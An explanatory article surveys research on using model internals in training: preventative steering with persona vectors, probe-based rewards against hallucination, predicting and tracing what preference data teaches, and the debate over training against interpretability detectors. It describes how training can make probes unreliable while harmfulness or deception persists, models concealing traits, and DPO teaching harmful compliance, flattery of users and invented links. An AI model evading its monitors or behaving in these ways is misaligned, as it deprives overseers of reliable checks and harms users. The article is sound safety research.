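Suppose a text has two tokens. A pirate feature has an activation of 2 at one of them, where g · d is −0.3, and is inactive at the other. Its effect is (2 × −0.3 + 0) / 2 = −0.3. Strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training on this text will probably strengthen it. In Goodfire's example, training would also affect features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with maths.

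Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate part of each gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate talk. Pirate talk still improves the model's fit to the training data, so the model learns to produce it another way. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation), which in practice means removing the incentive to learn something instead of blocking one way of learning it.

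### Steering during finetuning

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, show how this can work. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers start with a description of a character trait, such as flattery. They find the trait's direction with a difference of means, so they don't need a dictionary. In "preventative steering", they add this vector to the residual stream while finetuning the model on data that might teach the trait.

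Steering a model towards flattery during training can prevent it from learning to flatter. Suppose that fitting the data requires activations to move by 2 along the flattery direction. If steering already supplies the 2, training puts little pressure on the weights to produce it. When the developer turns steering off after training, the flattery should largely disappear.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire inserted the word "goblin" into about 5% of the training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of general tests. Steering the model towards goblins during the last stage of training greatly reduced these mentions.

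Steering was less successful when it worked against the data. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues steered the model towards refusal while training it on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Afterwards, the same refusal direction had less effect on the model. Steering towards refusal worked better when applied to the responses that the data marked as bad, many of which were refusals. The steering then accounted for those refusals, so training did less to teach the model to avoid them.

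Preventative steering also requires a way to find the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested three traits that prompts could not easily bring out or suppress. For these traits, the original method for building a persona vector rejected every pair of examples. The same could happen with a trait that a model conceals.

### Probes as a reward

In Goodfire's best-known training result, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors, or hallucinations. A strong language model with web search can check facts well, but using one to grade every attempt during reinforcement learning is very expensive.

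The "features" in the title are not the learned units of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers used attention probes, which learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training worked as follows:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks each claim that could be checked, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. If a claim looks false, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange.
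3. The original, untrained Gemma reads this reply. A probe on the original model's activations estimates whether the retraction or correction is a good one.
4. Reinforcement learning makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores each reply's legibility and relevance from its text. A reply with a probe score of 0.9 but a relevance of 0 gets no reward. The researchers also used a penalty to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40, because the model learns to retract claims more easily than to correct them.

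Hallucinations fell by 58% when the trained model was combined with probes that monitored its answers and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate after corrections were inserted as the model wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 30%. Goodfire's funding announcement, which credits training with halving hallucinations, therefore overstates its effect.

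Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler judge, the untrained Gemma grading its own corrections from 1 to 10. Using the probes to choose among 256 attempts produced a successful correction nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about a correction's quality that its written grades didn't. This comparison tested the probes for choosing answers, not as a reward during training.

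The researchers spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times as much, which matches the claim on Goodfire's home page.

Training hardly changed the model's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks moved by one point or less. The trained model also made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, and Gemini would have graded them as improvements. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

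### Predicting what preference data will teach

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its Olmo models. In June 2026 Goodfire published a study that used this material to predict what training would do, and Ai2 described the work in September. Outsiders can repeat much more of the study than they could if it had used a commercial model.

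The study is about direct preference optimization (DPO), a late stage of training in which each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such examples. DPO makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones, including in ways nobody intended.

This part of Goodfire's work does use a sparse autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues ran both responses in every example through Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Because single features were often too narrow, they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They also sorted the examples into 512 topics. For each cluster and topic they calculated

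Δ = (mean difference within the topic) − (mean difference elsewhere)

where the difference is how much more often the cluster's features are active in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose the difference for refusal features is −0.30 for harmful requests presented as fiction and 0.05 for everything else. Then Δ is −0.35, which suggests that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. The researchers discarded results whose sign differed between two halves of the data.

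They then trained the model and compared its responses before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much feature clusters changed across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes limited to particular kinds of prompt. These tests used prompts from Dolci and measured the outcome with the same dictionary, so they show that the method predicts changes in features. They are weaker evidence that it predicts behaviour on new prompts.

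But some of the predicted changes in behaviour did occur. DPO made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, partly because some preferred responses in the data complied with them. *Where do LLM values come from* also found that DPO made Olmo 3 7B less safe after earlier stages had made it safer. Goodfire's method also found that the model had learned stranger things, such as flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions, giving invented links on sensitive topics, and writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Hardly anyone would think to test for the last of these, so it is a good example of what a dictionary can find without labelled examples.

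### Which fixes worked

The most reliable fix for harmful compliance was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a harmful reply has a reward of 1 and an s of 0.9, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and an s of 0.1. With λ = 1, the new rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, so the harmful reply's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.2. With λ = 2, they are −0.8 and −0.2, so the model learns to prefer the refusal, whereas removing the example could only have kept it from learning to prefer the harmful reply.

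Bhalla and colleagues tried this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of DPO's improvement on Ai2's tests of general ability.

The narrower behaviours were harder to fix. On average, the best method reduced all four that the researchers targeted, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Goodfire acknowledges in *Predictive Data Debugging* that the method can identify more problems than it can fix.

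One experiment compared features with linear probes for reducing a single formatting habit, such as bold text. Using a probe often reduced tables and emoji too, because the probe had learned to detect any decorated text. Features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced formatting less overall. Feature splitting probably explains both results, since a feature for bold text in one context doesn't affect tables but also misses bold text elsewhere.

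### Tracing harm to individual examples

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses a simpler method and gives clearer numbers. It examines OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the prompt also contained an instruction about format or length.

The researchers took prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed and subtracted the average activations for the old response from those for the new one. They averaged these differences to get a single direction for the change. For each of the 378,000 training examples, they then subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, and ranked the examples by how closely this difference aligned with that direction. Examples near the top included ones in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request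 and the rejected response refused it.

They then changed the data and repeated the training:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 63% | No loss on tests of maths or following instructions |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in top-ranked examples | 78% | Small drop in maths |
| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | No drop in maths |

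Removing 30,000 examples chosen by the probe worked better than removing the same number chosen by GPT-5-mini or by a gradient-based method, but the other two methods did better when the researchers removed the fewest examples. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

This probe is a difference of means, so the researchers didn't need a dictionary to trace a known behaviour. They also grouped test prompts and training examples by similar differences in activations, without choosing a behaviour in advance, and one group again showed growing compliance with harmful requests. Researchers can therefore look for unexpected lessons without a dictionary, though a dictionary's labels may make them easier to recognise.

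### The objection to training on internals

Many safety researchers are uneasy about using a detector in training. Their argument has four premises:

1. A detector measures a sign of a behaviour, such as a pattern in activations, and not the behaviour itself.
2. Training on the detector's score rewards anything that improves the score, whether or not the behaviour improves.
3. If the score improves and the behaviour doesn't, the detector is no longer reliable.
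4. Developers need that detector, or a similar one, to check the finished model.

If all four hold, a developer could be left with a model that still misbehaves and fewer ways to notice. The strict version of this view is that nobody should ever train on interpretability signals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) attributes this version to Mowshowitz.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and experiments confirm that the failure described in the third can happen. In one study, researchers trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to lower their scores on a probe for harmfulness. When the probe stayed fixed during training, the scores fell but the models remained quite harmful. Goodfire agrees that naive versions of the idea fail in this way. It is still unclear whether better methods avoid the failure and whether developers can keep other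 detectors that still work.

### Reading from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues left the trained model's activations out of the reward. They ran each reply through the original Gemma and applied the probe to that model's activations, so the trained model could affect its reward only through the text it wrote. In the arrangement that failed above, a fixed probe was applied to the changing model itself.

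After training the model, the researchers ran the reward probes on its activations. The probes chose good corrections about as well as they had on the original model's activations. The probes for detecting false claims, which were not used in the reward, also still worked. On the trained model, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they detected 56% of all hallucinations.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one behaviour in one fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues accept that it might not hold with more training. Running the probe on a frozen copy protects the trained model's activations from direct pressure, but it also makes the probe more like an ordinary reward model, which scores text. The trained model might still learn to write text that scores well without being correct.

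### Updating the probe as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* tests a riskier approach, in which the probe reads the model in training but keeps learning too. After each change to the model, the researchers trained the probe a little further on labelled examples. For each token with a probe score z, the loss was

max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, while one with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The probe therefore stops influencing training once it classifies the text as harmless with fair confidence.

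This made the models much less harmful while keeping at least 95% of their general ability. It also made Qwen3 14B more honest under pressure. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the trained models about as well as in the original ones.

The models' behaviour did not always change in ways a developer would want. They rarely refused harmful requests, and often reinterpreted them as innocent ones. When asked about making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". This answer is harmless, but less open than a refusal. The labelled examples also came from existing datasets, whereas updating a probe for deception that a model conceals would require examples that developers already know to be deceptive.

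### Holding detectors out

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training tools run on every example, so they must take little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test happens only once, so it can use slow and thorough methods, such as language models that interpret activations.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested a simple version, with separate probes for training and checking. When the preferences for DPO came from the training probe, the held-out probes stayed accurate. They lost much more accuracy when the preferences came from a text-only classifier, so keeping the model's internals out of training did not protect the probes. Ordinary finetuning against a probe preserved the held-out probes' accuracy less well than DPO did. In every case, newly trained probes regained high accuracy.

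A held-out check can use the model's behaviour instead of its activations. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes training models to be open about relying on a hint in the prompt. The researchers used a probe in training and a separate behavioural measure to check that the improvement wasn't an artefact of the probe.

Such checks help only if they can fail independently. Two probes trained on the same layer and the same examples may miss the same things. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools have a broader version of this problem, because they all rely on similar assumptions about how models represent concepts.

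### Using internals to choose data

Choosing data puts the least optimization pressure on a detector. When a probe provides the reward, it repeatedly scores what the model writes, and training favours whatever scores best. A probe that only selects examples runs before training starts, and the model learns from the remaining data without being scored by it. The OLMo 2 study used GPT-5-mini to measure the fall in harmful responses, so the result doesn't depend on the probe still being accurate.

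Reward shaping on preference data lies between these cases. The penalty changes what the model learns from each example, but the responses are already in the dataset, so the model can't improve its score by writing new ones.

A detector can stop working even if it is left out of training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which reinforcement learning that didn't use deception probes still reduced their average AUC on unfamiliar data to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on honest contexts ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts ranked them perfectly at the final layer, so the information was still there. Developers therefore need to retest their detectors after any substantial training.

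Filtering also leaves in whatever the detector misses. If a team keeps changing the data until the same probe gives a good result, the team itself is selecting for a good score. Teams still need to test the model's behaviour separately.

When developers can trace a behaviour to particular training examples, changing the data is the safer first choice. Changing the data can't help much when the behaviour arises from the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, as reward hacking often does. A reward based on the model's internals might be most useful in those cases, but the experiments described here don't test it against a capable model that is trying to hide something.

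Nanda thinks this is a reason to do the research. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), written partly in response to criticism of Goodfire, he says he doesn't know whether using such methods on the strongest models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He expects little immediate risk or benefit, because labs would have to rebuild highly optimised training systems to use internals. A commenter on the post doubts this, and asks why a lab couldn't just use internals in the later stages of training.
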